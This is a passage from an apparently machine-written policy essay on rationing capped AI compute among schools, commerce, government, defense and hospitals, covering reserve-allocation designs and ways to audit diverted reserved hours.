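Other people also gain from a pupil's education, including future employers and fellow citizens, so families may buy too little of it. Schools could make up the shortfall more easily in rich countries than in poor ones. At the allowance in the table and the token prices above, a pupil would use about $9 of service a year. American public schools spend well over $10,000 per pupil. The World Bank and UNESCO's *Education Finance Watch 2024* puts average public spending in low-income countries at $55 per child, so $9 would take about a sixth of it.

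### Why commerce can mostly pay its own way

Commerce is the heaviest user and the best able to pay. Pichai said that more than 375 Google Cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, and that top companies were using about a trillion a day. Google was still short of capacity in July, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

Supporters of permits argue that companies know better than officials what an hour of compute is worth to them, and the same argument supports letting price ration commercial use. A retailer that misjudges that value also bears most of the loss.

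Companies also have room to economize. Pichai calculated that the top companies could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model. Google sells that model, so the figure is partly promotional, but many companies had reportedly used up their annual token budgets by May, so they had good reason to look for savings.

A company may be willing to pay more for AI use than that use is worth to society as a whole. AdExchanger reported that Google's models generated more than 1.5 billion pieces of advertising material in the third quarter of 2026. If better advertisements let one shoe company take customers from another, both companies will pay for them, but the public will gain little. Under a cap, making these advertisements would use computing hours that a laboratory could have had. A tax could discourage the most wasteful uses, but somebody would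 have to decide which advertisements were wasteful.

Commerce also includes payment systems, food distribution and fraud checks, which other people depend on and can't be delayed. The companies that run them can usually pay for a high class of service, so they don't need a cheaper rate. A start-up with a good idea and little cash has a better case for help, though a loan would let it buy compute without anyone reserving hours for it.

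### Government and defense as users

Most office work in government can wait or use a smaller model. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive. However, a delay of even a few minutes in emergency dispatch or defense against cyberattacks could do serious harm.

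Price is a poor guide to the value of public services. When a benefits office takes two weeks longer to process a claim, the claimant goes without money and the office loses nothing, so the office will bid too little for faster service. It might not have to bid if AI companies offer access for almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. But such offers, like donations to public research, would probably shrink under a cap.

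Defense could outbid nearly everyone and can claim priority through rated orders. Its needs are the least certain of the six. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened an AI service, GenAI.mil, to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. If each used 50,000 tokens a working day, they would use less than the basic medical estimate. If they used tokens at the average rate of Meta's employees, they would use more in one day than American doctor visits would require in a year.

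Some military work, such as identifying an incoming missile, is extremely urgent, while planning spare-parts deliveries can wait overnight. National security benefits people who don't pay for it directly, but much of the value of military AI depends on what rivals have. If a worldwide cap reduced every country's military use by the same proportion, each country would lose less security than it would by cutting alone.

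### Reserves, from ventilators to GPU-hours

A government can protect part of a use of AI by reserving some compute for it, without giving all of that use top priority. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez worked out rules for such reserves in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, first released in 2020. Many plans for a ventilator shortage had relied on a single ranking of patients. If health workers came first in that ranking, they might take every ventilator. New York's planners had rejected giving them priority partly for that reason. With a reserve, health workers could come first for, say, a fifth of the ventilators, while doctors allocated the rest by medical need.

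Each share in a reserve system has its own eligibility rules and ranking, and one person can qualify for several shares. Pathak and colleagues add that no unit should go unused while someone eligible for it goes without, and that nobody should get a unit from a share while a higher-ranked applicant to that share gets nothing.

Massachusetts didn't adopt the team's proposal for ventilators, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Sönmez's account of this work. But over the next year, other authorities used reserve systems for vaccines, antivirals and antibody treatments. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center allocated the COVID-19 drug remdesivir through a related design, a weighted lottery that gave some patients better odds than others. A similar lottery could suit schools, because reviewers would often struggle to say which of two ordinary classrooms deserved more tokens.

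The order in which officials fill the shares can matter as much as their size. Suppose a cap leaves 100 million GPU-hours, of which 20 million are reserved for hospitals and 80 million go to the highest bidders. Hospitals want 40 million hours, and they bid enough to win 15 million of these on the open market but too little to win the other 25 million.

| Which share officials fill first | Hospital hours from the open share | Hospital hours from the reserve | Total |
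|---|---|---|---|
| Open share | 15 million | 20 million | 35 million |
| Reserve, highest hospital bids first | 0 | 20 million | 20 million |

In the second row, the hospitals' strongest bids use up 15 million reserved hours, although they would have won on the open market anyway, and the weaker bids left over lose there. Boston had the same problem when it reserved half the places at each school for children who lived nearby. *Reserve Design* (Dur and colleagues, 2018) showed that the reserve had almost no effect because the city filled those places first. A law that promised hospitals 20% of AI serving could have just as little effect if it didn't specify the order in which reserved and open hours are allocated.

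Unused hours have to be reassigned sooner than unused vaccines, because vaccines keep for a while in a freezer and hours can't be stored. A provider could run interruptible jobs on the hospitals' chips and stop them when a hospital sent a request. Deciding who gets the money from those jobs is harder. If hospitals keep the full market value of the hours they release, they have a reason to skimp on AI for patients, although they might do more good by spending the money on nurses. But they have no reason to save hours if they get nothing for them. When an hour costs hospitals $3 and sells for $5, letting them keep $1 of the difference would be a reasonable compromise.

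Defense's share is the hardest to set, because the people who know what the armed forces need can't publish it and have good reason to ask for too much. The United States has a similar problem with its intelligence budget. Members of Congress review the details in secret, and the government publishes the total. A legislature could set a public ceiling on defense's GPU-hours after a committee with security clearance examined the request. If the defense ministry also had to pay the market price for every hour, an inflated request would use up more of its own budget. In an emergency, the ministry could exceed the ceiling for, say, 30 days and then give back the extra hours over the following year.

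Under an international cap, rivals could learn something useful even from a published total. The agreement could limit each country's total serving compute and leave the division to national law, so that foreign inspectors would count chips without asking what they were for. But other countries then couldn't tell whether the compute went to hospitals or to planning an attack.

### Can anyone check what the hours are for?

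Diverting cheap reserved hours would be profitable. If hospitals pay $3 an hour and everyone else pays $5, a hospital that resells 1,000 hours at $5 makes $2,000. With a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $40,000 to make reselling unprofitable on average.

People already resell AI access on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. In one case, a reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to spot. Under a cap, a stolen hospital password would be much more valuable than an ordinary one.

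Providers can restrict the medical rate to the accounts of licensed hospitals, but it is harder to tell whether a hospital's request is medical. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose put all outside service into one category, whatever its purpose. For companies' own research, they suggest a spot check that would also work here. The company describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of reserved hours were falsely labeled, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false label (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1% were, the chance would be 26%, and the auditor would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

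Software could check every request, but it would wrongly flag many honest users. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests carry a false medical label, and a program correctly classifies 95% of false requests and 95% of honest ones. It would flag 19 of the 20 false requests and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so 72% of the flagged requests would be honest. A provider could use such a program to choose which accounts to investigate, but shouldn't refuse service to patients based on its flags.

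Privacy also limits what inspectors can read, because the proposed logs would hold no text from customers who opt out of data retention, as many hospitals would. A hospital's own auditors could read a sample instead, under the confidentiality rules that already cover its staff. Officials could also compare a hospital's total use with its number of visits. But Natarajan and colleagues report that the same text took 1.57 times as many tokens in Spanish as in English with one OpenAI tokenizer and 1.33 times as many with another, so use per visit would vary even among honest hospitals. It could vary even more between a hospital that combined its questions and one that sent them separately. The comparison might catch a hospital that used 50 times the normal amount, but it would miss one that resold a tenth of its hours.

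A list of hospital accounts would also miss patients who ask for themselves. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. Seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. People ask these questions from the same general-purpose accounts they use for homework and holiday plans. If providers served health questions first, people could mention a symptom in an unrelated request to get priority. A personal allowance would cover patients' questions without anyone having to read them.

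Another approach is to make diverted service less useful. Several governments dye the low-tax diesel they allow farmers to use, so that inspectors can recognize it in an ordinary car. A medical service could similarly run only inside hospital software and refuse to write advertisements or general computer code. That would work for reading scans and drafting notes, but it would be much harder for science, because a coding agent's work for a cancer laboratory can look just like its work for a bank. Officials would instead have to give the hours to a named project and check afterwards how the laboratory used them.
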